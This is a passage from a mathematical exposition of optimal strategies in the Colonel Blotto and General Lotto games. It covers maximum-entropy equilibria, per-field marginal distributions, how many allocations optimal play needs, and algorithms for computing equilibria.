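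In the running example, Blotto has no optimal pure strategy, but in the smaller Lotto game the pure strategy (4,3,2,1,0) is optimal. It draws with each of the 12 types that have at most four units on every field, including itself, and beats the other 18. A Blotto player can therefore play optimally by shuffling (4,3,2,1,0) every time, which seems to be the strategy meant in the 2020 explanation.

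The reduction discards every optimal strategy that isn't symmetric. In Lotto, the coin toss between (3,2,1,0) and (1,0,3,2) becomes the single list (3,2,1,0), from which we can't tell that two arrangements would have been enough. We can use Lotto to find an optimal strategy and the value of the game, but not to find how few allocations a player needs.

### The maximum-entropy equilibrium

There is one optimal strategy that has to be even over rearrangements, namely the one with the greatest entropy. The Shannon entropy of a mixed strategy p is

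H(p) = the sum of p(x) log(1/p(x)) over all allocations x that p uses

Entropy is 0 for a pure strategy and largest when all allocations are equally likely. Balduzzi and colleagues chose the maximum-entropy equilibrium for rating programs by their results against one another, because adding a copy of a program then doesn't change the ratings. Rearrangements of an allocation aren't copies, since (4,3,2,1,0) and (0,4,3,2,1) get different results against most opponents, but the maximum-entropy equilibrium still gives them equal probability.

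There is only one maximum-entropy equilibrium. Entropy is strictly concave, so an equal mixture of two different strategies has more entropy than the average of their entropies. If two different optimal strategies both had the greatest entropy, their equal mixture would also be optimal and have even more entropy, which is impossible. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) gives a short proof along these lines and adds that both players of a symmetric zero-sum game have the same maximum-entropy strategy.

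For uniqueness, Czarnecki and colleagues cite *Maximum Entropy Correlated Equilibria* (Ortiz, Schapire and Kakade, 2007). That paper is about correlated equilibria, in which the players may coordinate through a shared signal such as a traffic light. Correlated equilibria are the solutions of a set of linear inequalities, so they form a convex set in every game. Nash equilibria generally don't form a convex set, but the optimal strategies in a zero-sum game do, which is enough for the uniqueness argument.

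The maximum-entropy equilibrium strategy p gives all rearrangements of an allocation equal probability. For any permutation g of the battlefields, gp is also optimal, and it has the same entropy as p because it only reassigns the same probabilities among the allocations. Only one optimal strategy has maximum entropy, so gp = p. The support of p is therefore made up of complete types, meaning that it contains either every rearrangement of an allocation or none.

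The support also contains every allocation that any optimal strategy uses. Suppose that p left out an allocation x and that some optimal strategy q used it. Consider a player who follows q with a small probability t and p otherwise:

1. This mixture is optimal, by the second step of the averaging theorem.
2. It plays x with probability t·q(x), which adds t·q(x)·log(1/(t·q(x))) to the entropy.
3. Changing the probabilities of the allocations that p already used costs at most some fixed multiple of t.
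4. As t shrinks, the logarithm grows without limit, so for a small enough t the gain outweighs the cost.

The mixture would then have more entropy than p, which contradicts the choice of p as the maximum-entropy equilibrium. So p has the largest support of all optimal strategies.

In the running example, that support consists of the 381 allocations with at most four units on every field, which make up 12 of the 30 types. No optimal strategy can use an allocation with five or more units on some field, because such allocations lose on average to the shuffled (4,3,2,1,0), which is optimal. Each of the other 12 types occurs in some optimal mixture. For example, playing (2,2,2,2,2) with probability 1/6 and a shuffled (4,4,2,0,0) with probability 5/6 is optimal, since it scores at least 0 against all 30 types.

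Symmetry determines how to divide probability within a type, but not between types. Playing all 381 allocations equally often isn't optimal, because (3,3,2,2,0) beats that strategy by an average of 17/381 of a field per game, or about 0.04. The maximum-entropy equilibrium removes this weakness by adjusting the probabilities slightly. It plays (2,2,2,2,2) about 0.13% of the time, each rearrangement of (4,3,2,1,0) about 0.27%, and each rearrangement of (4,4,1,1,0) and (4,3,3,0,0) about 0.33%.

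The 12 types in the support have 32 rearrangements each on average, and the 18 types outside it have 34, so the support isn't large because strong types have more rearrangements than weak ones. It is large because many types draw with the shuffled (4,3,2,1,0) and the maximum-entropy rule includes every type it can. Czarnecki and colleagues are right that the symmetry forces uniform play in this equilibrium, but that result depends as much on the choice of equilibrium as on the game.

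### Computing a symmetric equilibrium

Other rules besides maximising entropy also select symmetric equilibria. Tewolde and colleagues prove that, for any strictly convex function f, the equilibrium of any two-player zero-sum game that minimises the sum of f(probability) over all pure strategies respects every symmetry of the game. The proof uses the averaging theorem again. If the minimiser weren't symmetric, averaging its copies under the game's symmetries would give an equilibrium with a smaller sum.

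Taking f to be the square gives a practical method. The optimal strategies are the solutions of a list of linear inequalities, and minimising a sum of squares over such a set takes time polynomial in the size of the payoff table. The method doesn't require knowing the symmetries in advance, which is useful because they can be hard to find. Tewolde and colleagues show that deciding whether a game has any symmetry other than leaving everything in place is as hard as the same question about networks, for which nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm. In Blotto, the K! rearrangements are clear from the rules, so it is quicker to solve Lotto.

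However, minimizing the sum of squares doesn't guarantee the largest support. The proof above works because entropy rises at an unbounded rate when an unused allocation first gets a little probability. The sum of squares barely changes in that case. Two programs that both return a symmetric equilibrium of the same Blotto game may therefore report supports of different sizes.

Requiring symmetry doesn't lower the payoff a player can guarantee in a zero-sum game, because all optimal strategies guarantee the same value. In other games, it can lower payoffs. Tewolde and colleagues give an example in which two players each pick a colour and, if they match, score 12 points for yellow, blue or green and 10 for red. If they can't communicate and must treat the three better colours alike, they average 4 points by mixing evenly over those colours, so their best symmetric choice is red, which scores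 10 points instead of 12.

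## How an optimal strategy spreads units on each field

In the running example, one optimal strategy uses 381 allocations and another uses three. Both can be optimal because Blotto scores each field separately, so it helps to look at one field at a time.

### Why only the marginal distributions count

The payoff is a sum over fields, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. A player who draws x from a mixed strategy therefore scores, against a fixed allocation y, an average of

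[P(x₁ > y₁) − P(x₁ < y₁)] + … + [P(x_K > y_K) − P(x_K < y_K)]

Each bracket depends only on the marginal distribution on its own field, which is how often the player puts each number of units there. This is true even though the numbers on different fields must add up to N and so depend on one another. Two strategies with the same marginals therefore get the same average payoff against every opponent.

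With N = 6 and K = 4, for example, the coin toss between (3,2,1,0) and (1,0,3,2) has the same marginals as one between (3,0,1,2) and (1,2,3,0). Against (2,2,1,1), the first coin toss draws every game, while the second wins half its games by one field and loses the other half by one field. Both average 0. (This relies on a payoff that adds up over fields, so it fails when only a majority of fields counts.)

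### Equal chances from 0 to 2m

Suppose K divides N, so that the average m = N/K is a whole number, and suppose a player's strategy puts each number from 0 to 2m on every field with probability 1/(2m+1). An opponent who puts y units on a field, with y at most 2m, beats y of these numbers and loses to 2m − y of them. The opponent's average gain there is

(y − (2m − y)) / (2m + 1) = (y − m) / (m + 1/2)

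An opponent who puts more than 2m units on a field always wins it and gains 1, but the formula gives at least (m + 1)/(m + 1/2), which is more than 1. The opponent's K numbers add up to N = Km, so the formula's values add up to 0 over all fields. The opponent's total is therefore 0 if they put at most 2m units on every field and negative otherwise, so any strategy with these marginals is optimal.

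The same calculation shows why no optimal strategy puts more than twice the average on a field. With N = 10 and K = 5, each of the first four units on a field is worth 0.4 to the opponent. The fifth is worth only 0.2, because it only turns an occasional tie at four units into a win, and the sixth is worth nothing. An opponent who puts more than four units on a field must take the extra units from fields where each was worth 0.4. On average, the allocation (5,2,2,1,0) loses by 0.2 fields per game, and (10,0,0,0,0) loses by 2.2. Both score below 0 against this optimal strategy, so no optimal strategy uses them.

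*An Equilibrium Analysis of the Arad-Rubinstein Game* proves that, when K is even and divides N, this cap is the only restriction, because some optimal strategy uses every allocation with at most 2m units on each field. The proof swaps numbers between allocations. With N = 8 and K = 4, a player can pick s and t independently and uniformly from 0 to 4 and play (s, 4−s, t, 4−t). Each number from 0 to 4 is then equally likely on every field. This strategy never produces (4,2,1,1), but it produces (4,0,1,3) and (2,2,3,1) with probability 1/25 each. Replacing these two with (4,2,1,1) and (2,0,3,3) leaves the same two numbers on every field, so the marginals don't change and the new strategy is also optimal.

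### Odd numbers and even numbers

When the opponent raises a field from h units to h + 1, a tie becomes a win if the player has h units there, and a loss becomes a tie if the player has h + 1. Each change is worth one point, so the extra unit adds P(h) + P(h+1) to the opponent's expected score, where P is the player's marginal distribution on that field. If this sum is the same for every unit up to the cap, the opponent has no reason to prefer one field to another. The sum is constant when the probabilities are all equal, and also when they alternate between two values.

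The two extreme cases are the building blocks of Hart's solution:

- The odd distribution gives 1, 3, …, 2m − 1 probability 1/m each. An opponent with y units gains (y − m)/m, up to y = 2m.
- The even distribution gives 0, 2, …, 2m probability 1/(m+1) each. An opponent with y units gains (y − m)/(m + 1), up to y = 2m + 1.

Beyond those points the opponent gains less than the formula gives. Both distributions average m units, so the opponent's total gain over all fields is at most 0 against either one or any mixture of the two. The uniform distribution on the whole numbers from 0 to 2m is the mixture that uses the even distribution with probability (m+1)/(2m+1).

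In the running example, optimal play allows no other marginals. The 381 allocations with at most four units per field all score exactly 0 against every optimal strategy, so moving one unit between two fields of such an allocation, without exceeding four, can't change its score. Each of the first four units on a field therefore adds the same amount to the opponent's score, and this amount is the same on all five fields. An optimal strategy must then place 0, 2 or 4 units on a field with probability a each, and 1 or 3 units with probability b each, where 3a + 2b = 1 and a and b are the same on every field.

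This makes Czarnecki and colleagues' claim about symmetry more exact. In this game, an optimal player must use the same marginal distribution on all five fields, but need not play every rearrangement of an allocation with equal probability.

### General Lotto

Hart (2015), in *Game Theoretical Snapshots*, gets from Blotto to General Lotto in two steps. First, the fields become indistinguishable, as in Colonel Lotto, and one field picked at random decides the result. The number of units a player has on that field is then a random variable with mean N/K. Second, each player may choose any distribution over the non-negative integers with that mean. The payoff is P(X > Y) − P(X < Y), where X and Y are the two players' draws. The budget now holds only on average, so a single draw can exceed N.

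When both players have the same whole-number mean m, the optimal strategies are exactly the mixtures of the odd and even distributions. Dziubiński and Jahn restate this theorem of Hart's in *Discrete Two Player All-Pay Auction with Complete Information* and use it to solve an auction in which both bidders pay their bids but only the higher bidder wins the prize. For a prize worth 6 to both bidders, each can bid 0, 2 or 4 with equal probability. Against this strategy, raising a bid by one raises the chance of winning by 1/6, which is worth exactly the one unit it costs. In General Lotto, the limit on the mean has the same effect as a price per unit.

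Boix-Adserà, Edelman and Jayanti (2020), in *The Multiplayer Colonel Blotto Game*, trace the game to Bell and Cover, who had investment in mind, and to Roger Myerson, who used it in 1993 to study elections. Myerson chose the looser budget constraint because the hardest part of Blotto was finding joint distributions whose numbers always add up to the total.

### Making the numbers add up

Drawing the five numbers independently doesn't work in the running example, because five draws from 0 to 4 add up to 10 in only 381 of 3,125 cases, or about 12%. Discarding the other cases changes the marginals, since a middle number on one field leaves more ways to complete the total. Among the 381 allocations, a given field has two units in 85 and none in 68, so playing all 381 equally often is not quite optimal.

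Parity is another obstacle. K odd numbers can add up to N only if N and K are both odd or both even, and even numbers can add up to N only if N is even. Dziubiński credits Hart with proving that, when K divides N, these necessary conditions are also sufficient:

| K | m | Odd distribution on every field | Even distribution on every field |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| even | any | possible | possible |
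| odd | odd | possible | impossible |
| odd | even | impossible | possible |

At least one of the two is always possible, so there is an optimal strategy of this kind whenever K divides N. If K is even, the player pairs the fields and splits 2m units within each pair, choosing at random among (0, 2m), (2, 2m−2), ..., (2m, 0). If K is odd, the player pairs all but three fields, which share 3m units. Dziubiński lists m + 1 ways to divide these units that together contain each even number from 0 to 2m exactly three times. For m = 2, the divisions are (0,2,4), (2,4,0) and (0,4,2).

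Joining these rows to the three splits of a pair, (0,4), (2,2) and (4,0), gives the allocations (0,2,4,0,4), (2,4,0,2,2) and (0,4,2,4,0) for the running example. The strategy is to pick one of the three at random and shuffle it, which produces a rearrangement of (0,0,2,4,4) with probability 2/3 and one of (0,2,2,2,4) with probability 1/3. The result has 2 × 2/3 + 1 × 1/3 = 5/3 zeros on average, and also 5/3 twos and 5/3 fours. Shuffling spreads these evenly over the five fields, so each field has 0, 2 or 4 units with probability 1/3 each.

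To produce the odd distribution, the player puts one unit on every field and then distributes the rest using the even strategy for an average of m − 1. With 15 units on five fields, this gives rearrangements of (1,1,3,5,5) with probability 2/3 and of (1,3,3,3,5) with probability 1/3.

Whenever K divides N, a strategy can also give every number from 0 to 2m an equal chance on each field. In the running example, randomly shuffling (0,1,2,3,4) does this, because each number appears on a given field in 24 of the 120 rearrangements, or 1/5. With N = 6 and K = 3, no single allocation contains all the numbers from 0 to 4, so the solution in *An Equilibrium Analysis of the Arad-Rubinstein Game* mixes several types. It gives probability 1/10 to (2,2,2) and to each rearrangement of (3,3,0) and (4,1,1), and 1/20 to each rearrangement of (4,2,0).

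### Comparing optimal strategies

With 10 units on five fields, the odd distribution is impossible, because five odd numbers can't add up to 10. An allocation can contain at most four odd numbers, and some optimal strategies use only allocations with four. One such strategy plays (1,1,2,3,3), (0,1,3,3,3) and (1,1,1,3,4) with probability 1/3 each, randomly shuffling the numbers across the fields every time. Each field then gets one unit with probability 2/5, three with probability 2/5, and 0, 2 or 4 with probability 1/15 each.

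The table gives the opponent's average gain on a single field against this strategy and the two described above:

| Units the opponent puts on the field | All rearrangements of (0,1,2,3,4) | Even numbers only | As many odd numbers as possible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −0.80 | −0.67 | −0.93 |
| 1 | −0.40 | −0.33 | −0.47 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | +0.40 | +0.33 | +0.47 |
| 4 | +0.80 | +0.67 | +0.93 |
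| 5 or more | +1 | +1 | +1 |

In every column the first four units are worth the same amount each, so an opponent who stays within the cap always averages 0. The strategies differ only in how much an opponent loses by exceeding it. The allocation (5,2,2,1,0) breaks even against the even-number strategy, but loses 0.2 of a field per game to the strategy in the first column and 0.4 to the one in the third. Because it loses to those two, it can't belong to an optimal strategy.

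Changing the value of a tie also rules out some of these strategies. *An Equilibrium Analysis of the Arad-Rubinstein Game* studies a game from an experiment by Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein, in which people divided 120 units over six fields and a tied field counted for neither player. This game is not zero-sum, but choosing each number from 0 to 2m with equal chance on each field is still an equilibrium strategy, because the chance of a tie is 1/(2m+1) whichever number up to 2m the opponent chooses. If a player uses only even numbers, the opponent does better by switching to odd numbers, which never tie. When K is even and divides N, the paper proves that only marginals with equal chances remain in equilibrium if a tie is worth slightly more or slightly less than half a field.

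### When K does not divide N

If N/K is not a whole number, let f be its whole part and R the remainder, so that N = fK + R. The odd distribution, over the odd numbers from 1 to 2f + 1, has average f + 1, and the even distribution, over the even numbers from 0 to 2f, has average f. Against either one, an additional unit gains the opponent 1/(f + 1). A player can use the odd distribution on R of the fields and the even one on the other K − R. The player's averages then add up to N, so the opponent's gains again add up to at most 0.

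Borel's 1921 note covers the game with 7 units on three fields, where f = 2 and R = 1. Playing (1,2,4), (3,4,0) and (5,0,2) with probability 1/3 each puts 1, 3 or 5 units on the first field and 0, 2 or 4 on each of the others, with equal probability. An opponent whose allocation y has at most five units on each field has an expected gain of (y₁ − 3)/3 + (y₂ − 2)/3 + (y₃ − 2)/3 = 0. The coin toss between (3,2,1,0) and (1,0,3,2) works the same way, with f = 1 and the odd distribution on the first and third fields. These strategies treat the fields differently. In Borel's game, the first field gets three units on average and the others get two.

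This simple division is sometimes impossible because of parity. With N = 4 and K = 3, one odd number and two even ones can't add up to 4. The number of fields that get an odd number of units must instead vary between 0 and 2, averaging 1. It is optimal to play (2,2,0) half the time and (3,1,0) the other half, shuffling the numbers randomly across the fields.

The cap also differs slightly from twice the average. An opponent breaks even with up to 2f + 1 units on a field and loses on average with more. In Borel's game, the cap is 5 and twice the average is 4⅔.

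### Budgets that divide without limit

When players can divide their budgets as finely as they like, the difference between odd and even disappears. With a budget of 1, the average per field is 1/K. Suppose a player's marginal distribution on each field is uniform between 0 and 2/K. An opponent who puts a share y ≤ 2/K on a field wins it with probability Ky/2 and gains Ky − 1 on average. The opponent's shares add up to 1, so these gains add up to K − K = 0. An opponent who exceeds 2/K on some field does worse.

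In General Lotto with divisible units and equal means a, the uniform distribution between 0 and 2a is the only optimal strategy. Hart proves its optimality in one line. If X is uniform on this interval and the opponent draws Y with mean a, then

P(Y > X) = (1/2a) × the integral of P(Y > x) from x = 0 to 2a ≤ (1/2a) × E[Y] = 1/2

because the integral of P(Y > x) over all x from 0 upwards is the mean of Y.

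The shares must also add up to 1 every time. With two fields, one field gets a uniformly random share and the other gets the rest. For three fields, Borel and Ville's solution uses an equilateral triangle whose height represents the budget. The distances from any point in the triangle to its three sides add up to the height, so every point is an allocation. The player places a hemisphere on the largest disc that fits in the triangle, picks a point uniformly at random on the hemisphere's surface, and drops it straight down onto the disc. By a theorem of Archimedes, the area of a sphere between two parallel planes that cut it depends only on the distance between them. The point's distance to each side is therefore uniform between 0 and the disc's diameter, which is two thirds of the height, or 2/K for K = 3. Gross and Wagner's hemisphere strategy is the same construction.

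The method extends to any larger number of equal fields. In a regular polygon with K sides, the distances from any interior point to the sides also add up to a constant, and the diameter of the inscribed disc is 2/K of that constant. A player can also split the fields into pairs, with one set of three if K is odd, and give each group a share of the budget proportional to its number of fields.

Roberson, in *The Colonel Blotto game with applications to the economic, military and political sciences*, first finds the marginal distributions and then joins them into a single distribution over allocations. For equal budgets and K equal fields, where K is at least three, each marginal must be uniform between 0 and 2/K of the budget. *The Asymmetric Colonel Blotto Game* (2017) also proves that the marginals are unique for three fields and equal forces, and finds a family of equilibria that share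 them. It adds that no single amount has positive probability in equilibrium, so ties have probability zero and the tie-breaking rule makes no difference.

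## How many allocations optimal play uses

When budgets can be divided into any amounts and there are three or more equal fields, an optimal strategy must use infinitely many allocations, because the amount placed on each field must be uniformly distributed over an interval. When budgets come in whole units, an optimal strategy uses finitely many allocations, but different optimal strategies can use different numbers of them. In the running example, with N = 10 and K = 5, optimal strategies use from 3 to 381 allocations.

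### The most allocations

Suppose K divides N, so that optimal play never puts more than 2m units on a field. *An Equilibrium Analysis of the Arad-Rubinstein Game* proves, for even K, that every allocation within this cap appears in optimal play. The proof pairs up the fields, so it doesn't cover odd K, which includes the running example.

The equalizer theorem covers odd K. If a pure strategy scores exactly the value of the game against every optimal strategy of the opponent, then some optimal strategy includes it. T. E. S. Raghavan proved this in 1994, and *The Distribution of Optimal Strategies in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Brandl, 2016) uses it. The value of Blotto is 0, so an allocation is part of some optimal strategy unless an optimal strategy beats it on average.

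With three or more fields, each unit the opponent places on any field, up to the cap, is worth the same against every optimal strategy. All allocations within the cap therefore get the same score against such a strategy, and that score is 0 because optimal strategies consist of these allocations. By the theorem, each of these allocations appears in some optimal strategy, whether K is odd or even.

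The case N = 6 and K = 3 can be checked by hand. The cap is 4, and 19 of the 28 allocations stay within it. Here, an allocation's distance from (2,2,2) means the largest difference between any of its numbers and 2. The six rearrangements of (3,2,1) are at distance 1, and the twelve rearrangements of (4,2,0), (4,1,1) and (3,3,0) are at distance 2. A player can choose each of the 19 allocations with probability proportional to its distance, which is 1/30 at distance 1 and 1/15 at distance 2. The first field then gets 4 in three allocations at distance 2, with total probability 3/15 = 1/5. It gets 3 in two allocations at distance 1 and two at distance 2, with total probability 2/30 + 2/15 = 1/5. It also gets 0, 1 and 2 with probability 1/5 each, so this strategy is optimal.

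It leaves out only (2,2,2), which the optimal strategy given earlier for this game plays with probability 1/10. Tossing a coin to choose between the two strategies therefore uses all 19 allocations. The same method works for three fields and any m. There are 6r allocations at distance r, so the number within the cap is 1 + 6(1 + 2 + … + m) = 3m² + 3m + 1.

For more fields, it is easier to count the allocations that break the cap. In the running example, an allocation breaks it by putting five or more units on some field. Fix a field, put five units there and distribute the other five freely, which gives C(9,4) = 126 allocations. Over five fields that makes 630, but this counts the ten allocations like (5,5,0,0,0) twice. The number within the cap is therefore 1,001 − 630 + 10 = 381. In general it is

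C(N+K−1, K−1) − K × C(N−(2m+1)+K−1, K−1) + C(K,2) × C(N−2(2m+1)+K−1, K−1) − …

where the sum stops once the number of units left to distribute becomes negative.

| Units N | Fields K | All allocations | In some optimal strategy | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 3 | 28 | 19 | 68% |
| 9 | 3 | 55 | 37 | 67% |
| 12 | 3 | 91 | 61 | 67% |
| 5 | 5 | 126 | 51 | 40% |
| 10 | 5 | 1,001 | 381 | 38% |
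| 15 | 5 | 3,876 | 1,451 | 37% |
| 120 | 6 | 234,531,275 | 63,738,149 | 27% |
| 20 | 10 | 10,015,005 | 856,945 | 9% |

The number of allocations optimal play uses grows very quickly with both N and K, but their share of all allocations depends almost entirely on K. As N grows, the share settles at 2/3 for three fields, about 37% for five and about 8% for ten. It falls as K grows because a random allocation across many fields is likely to put more than twice the average on at least one of them.

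The 381 allocations of the running example, all of which the maximum-entropy equilibrium uses, make up 12 types:

| Rearrangements of each type | Types | Allocations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 120 | (4,3,2,1,0) | 120 |
| 30 | (4,4,2,0,0), (4,4,1,1,0), (4,3,3,0,0), (4,2,2,1,1), (3,3,2,2,0), (3,3,2,1,1) | 180 |
| 20 | (4,3,1,1,1), (4,2,2,2,0), (3,3,3,1,0), (3,2,2,2,1) | 80 |
| 1 | (2,2,2,2,2) | 1 |

### The fewest allocations

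A player who only wants to be safe needs far fewer allocations. When K is even and divides N, *An Equilibrium Analysis* gives a strategy that pairs up the fields and uses only 2m + 1 allocations, where m = N/K. The player picks a whole number s from 0 to 2m uniformly at random, then puts s units on the first field of each pair and 2m − s on the second. Each number from 0 to 2m is then equally likely on every field. With 120 units and six fields, there are 41 allocations, from (0,40,0,40,0,40) to (40,0,40,0,40,0).

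The paper extends this result to odd K. In the running example, the five cyclic shifts of (4,3,2,1,0) are enough for optimal play, since each number from 0 to 4 appears on each field exactly once. Each of these allocations beats two of the others and loses to two, as in rock-paper-scissors-lizard-Spock.

A player who shuffles (4,3,2,1,0) at random uses 120 allocations. These fall into 24 groups of five cyclic shifts, and choosing evenly within any one group is also optimal, so a player can get the same guarantee with only five allocations.

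Even five allocations are more than the running example requires. Consider a player who picks one of these three with equal probability:

- A = (0,2,4,0,4)
- B = (2,4,0,2,2)
- C = (4,0,2,4,0)

Each of the five fields gets 0, 2 or 4 units with equal probability. This is the uniform distribution on the even numbers from 0 to 4, so the mixture is optimal without any random permutation of the fields.

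The opponent can know all three allocations and still gain nothing. For example, (3,3,1,3,0) beats both A and B by one field, but loses to C by two. The three allocations also form a cycle among themselves:

| Winner | Loser | Result on each field | Payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B | A | win, win, loss, win, loss | +1 |
| C | B | win, loss, win, win, loss | +1 |
| A | C | loss, win, win, loss, win | +1 |

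A player can treat the game as rock-paper-scissors with allocations A, B and C and ignore the other 998. A and C are two of the 30 rearrangements of (4,4,2,0,0), and B is one of the 20 rearrangements of (4,2,2,2,0). The player can leave out the other 47 of these 50 rearrangements without lowering the payoff they can guarantee.

Every optimal strategy for this game uses at least three allocations. Optimal play puts 0, 2 and 4 units on every field equally often, and it must use at least one of these numbers, because five odd numbers can't add up to 10. So 0, 2 and 4 must all occur on every field, which takes at least three allocations.

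The same reasoning gives the minimum number of allocations for any K ≥ 3 that divides N. Let m = N/K. Across its allocations, an optimal strategy puts on each field every odd number below 2m, every even number from 0 to 2m, or both. There are m such odd numbers and m + 1 such even numbers, so the minimum is m when K odd numbers can add up to N, which requires that K is even or m is odd, and m + 1 otherwise. With 20 units on ten fields, a coin toss between (1,3,1,3,1,3,1,3,1,3) and (3,1,3,1,3,1,3,1,3,1) is optimal, although 856,945 allocations appear in some optimal strategy. With 120 units on six fields, 20 allocations are enough, although 63.7 million appear in some optimal strategy.

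A slightly different value for ties raises the minimum number of allocations only a little. For even K, the only optimal strategies are then those that make every number from 0 to 2m equally likely. These need at least 2m + 1 allocations, and the paired construction uses exactly that many.

With five units and five fields (N = K = 5), the allocation (1,1,1,1,1) never loses, so playing it every time is optimal. But all 51 allocations with at most two units per field appear in optimal strategies: (1,1,1,1,1) itself, the 20 rearrangements of (2,1,1,1,0) and the 30 rearrangements of (2,2,1,0,0). The symmetry between fields therefore allows optimal strategies that use many allocations, but doesn't require them.

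### Supports in random games

Large supports also occur in games with no symmetry between strategies. Brandl studied zero-sum games with n strategies and random payoffs, such as independent draws from a normal distribution. These games are symmetric only in that the two players are interchangeable.

Such a game with n pure strategies almost always has exactly one optimal strategy. Its support contains an odd number of pure strategies, and each odd-sized set is equally likely to be the support, with probability 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. With three pure strategies, each one is optimal on its own with probability 1/4. In the remaining quarter of games, the three form a cycle and optimal play mixes all of them.

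The reason for the odd numbers is a fact about determinants. Suppose the only optimal strategy used an even number of strategies, and leave one of them out:

1. The payoff table among the others has an odd number of rows. Swapping rows and columns keeps the determinant the same, but it also flips the sign of every entry, which reverses the sign of an odd-sized determinant. The determinant must therefore be 0.
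2. So there is a way to change the probabilities of these strategies that leaves every payoff within this smaller group unchanged.
3. The change, or its opposite, doesn't help an opponent who plays the strategy left out.
4. Strategies outside the support already lose on average, by the equalizer theorem, so a small enough change can't make them profitable.

Rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 gives a second optimal strategy, which contradicts the assumption that there was only one. The coin toss between (3,2,1,0) and (1,0,3,2) has a support of two allocations, which is enough to prove that the Blotto game with N = 6 and K = 4 has other optimal strategies.

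A given strategy belongs to half of all the odd-sized sets, so the support of a random game contains n/2 strategies on average. With 1,001 strategies, the average is about 500, and the chance that the support contains 381 or fewer is less than one in a trillion. The largest support in the running example is therefore smaller than the typical support of a random game of the same size. Blotto's largest support contains more than half of the allocations when there are three fields, but far less than half when there are ten. A large support isn't evidence of permutation symmetry, and the symmetry doesn't make the share of allocations in the support especially large.

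Blotto has unusually many optimal strategies. A random payoff table with 1,001 rows almost always has rank 1,000, meaning that 1,000 of its rows are linearly independent. In the running example, Blotto's table has rank at most KN = 50, because an allocation affects the result only through the number it places on each field. Players can therefore change their probabilities in many ways without changing any payoff.

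Brandl mentions a result by Gilbert Laffond and colleagues that a symmetric zero-sum game has only one optimal strategy if the payoffs between different strategies are all odd whole numbers. The game restricted to A, B and C meets this condition because every payoff between two of them is +1 or −1, and its only optimal strategy is to play each with probability 1/3. In the full game, many pairs of allocations draw or have a winning margin of two fields, so the result doesn't rule out more than one optimal strategy.

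### Computing optimal play without listing the allocations

In principle, a linear program finds an optimal strategy for any finite zero-sum game. It has one variable for each pure strategy and one constraint for each reply by the opponent. This works for 1,001 allocations, but larger games soon have too many to list. Algorithms avoid listing them by working with the marginal distributions, since only these affect the average payoff. The marginals consist of K(N + 1) probabilities, or 55 in the running example.

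Ahmadinejad, Dehghani and colleagues (2016), in *From Duels to Battlefields*, used this description in the first algorithm that solves the whole-unit game in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of N and K. It covers unequal budgets and fields of different values too. Its central step finds the best reply to given marginals one field at a time. Let v_i(h) be the opponent's average gain from putting h units on field i, and let best(i, t) be the most the opponent can gain on the first i fields with t units. Then

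best(i, t) = the largest value of best(i−1, t−h) + v_i(h) over all h from 0 to t

In the running example, a computer fills in a table of 55 entries instead of trying 1,001 replies.

The method shows that fast computation is possible, but it isn't practical. *Faster and Simpler Algorithm for Optimal Strategies of Blotto Game* (Behnezhad, Dehghani and colleagues, 2016) puts its running time on the order of N¹²K⁴, and a later estimate is N¹³K¹⁴. The paper replaces the method with a much smaller linear program, based on a network in which each point represents the number of units the player has placed so far. An allocation is a path through the network. For example, A = (0,2,4,0,4) passes through the running totals 0, 0, 2, 6, 6 and 10. A mixed strategy is one unit of flow through the network, divided among the paths according to their probabilities.

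Many mixed strategies produce the same flow. A, B and C each place a total of six units on the first three fields, so their paths meet after the third field. The player can combine the first three numbers of any of them with the last two numbers of any of them, which gives nine allocations, including A, B and C. Playing all nine equally often produces the same flow as playing only A, B and C equally often, so it is also optimal.

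To turn a flow back into a mixed strategy, the algorithm repeatedly picks a path that carries flow and subtracts the smallest flow on any of its links from every link on the path, until no flow is left. Each round adds one allocation to the strategy and empties at least one link, so the strategy never uses more allocations than the network has links, which is on the order of N²K. Behnezhad and colleagues also proved that, in general, any linear program for the optimal strategies needs at least on the order of N²K constraints.

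On an ordinary dual-core computer, their program solved the game with 20 units and 10 fields in 3.6 seconds, using 3,595 constraints in place of ten million allocations. With 30 units and 20 fields, it took a little over nine minutes. Vu, Loiseau and Silva (2018), in *Efficient Computation of Approximate Equilibria in Discrete Colonel Blotto Games*, found that the program needed more than a day for 75 units and 45 fields.

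The bound on the number of allocations a player needs can be lowered further, to KN. Because the probabilities on each field add up to 1 and the average total is N, only KN − 1 of the marginal probabilities can vary freely. By Carathéodory's theorem on convex sets, every mixed strategy therefore has the same marginals as one that uses at most KN allocations, whether or not K divides N. It also follows that, in the running example, every optimal strategy with more than 50 allocations is a mixture of optimal strategies with 50 or fewer.

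Two solvers can therefore return supports of different sizes and both be correct. The optimal strategies form a many-sided solid in a space of 1,001 dimensions. The simplex method moves from corner to corner and stops at one of them, and here every corner uses at most 50 allocations. Interior-point methods usually approach a point inside the solid, where all 381 allocations have positive probability.

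### Learning and sampling

Other algorithms simulate two players who learn by playing each other. In the multiplicative weights method, a player chooses each allocation with a probability that shrinks exponentially with the allocation's past losses. When both players do this in a zero-sum game, their average strategies over many rounds form an approximate equilibrium. It is difficult to sample from these distributions without listing every allocation.

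Beaglehole, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Sampling Equilibria*, solved this by exploiting the sum over fields. Since losses add up over fields, the weight of an allocation is a product of one factor w_i(h) for each field i with h units. Let Z(i, t) be the total weight of all ways to place t units on the first i fields. Then

Z(i, t) = the sum of w_i(h) × Z(i−1, t−h) over all h from 0 to t

If all the factors are 1, this recursion counts allocations, so Z(5, 10) = 1,001. Once the totals are known, the algorithm draws the number h for the last field with probability proportional to w_K(h) × Z(K−1, N−h), then works backward through the other fields in the same way. When there are many more units than fields, Beaglehole and colleagues approximate the totals, so the running time grows only with a power of log N.

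*Efficient Kernelized Learning in Polyhedral Games Beyond Full-Information* (Kontogiannis, Pollatos and colleagues, 2025) computes the weights exactly and combines them with a version of the method that also anticipates the next round's losses. Bringing both players within ε of the best they could do takes about NK³/ε steps per player, compared with about NK⁴/ε² for the earlier approach. In Blotto with more than two players, the method finds only coarse correlated equilibria, in which the players' choices may depend on one another.

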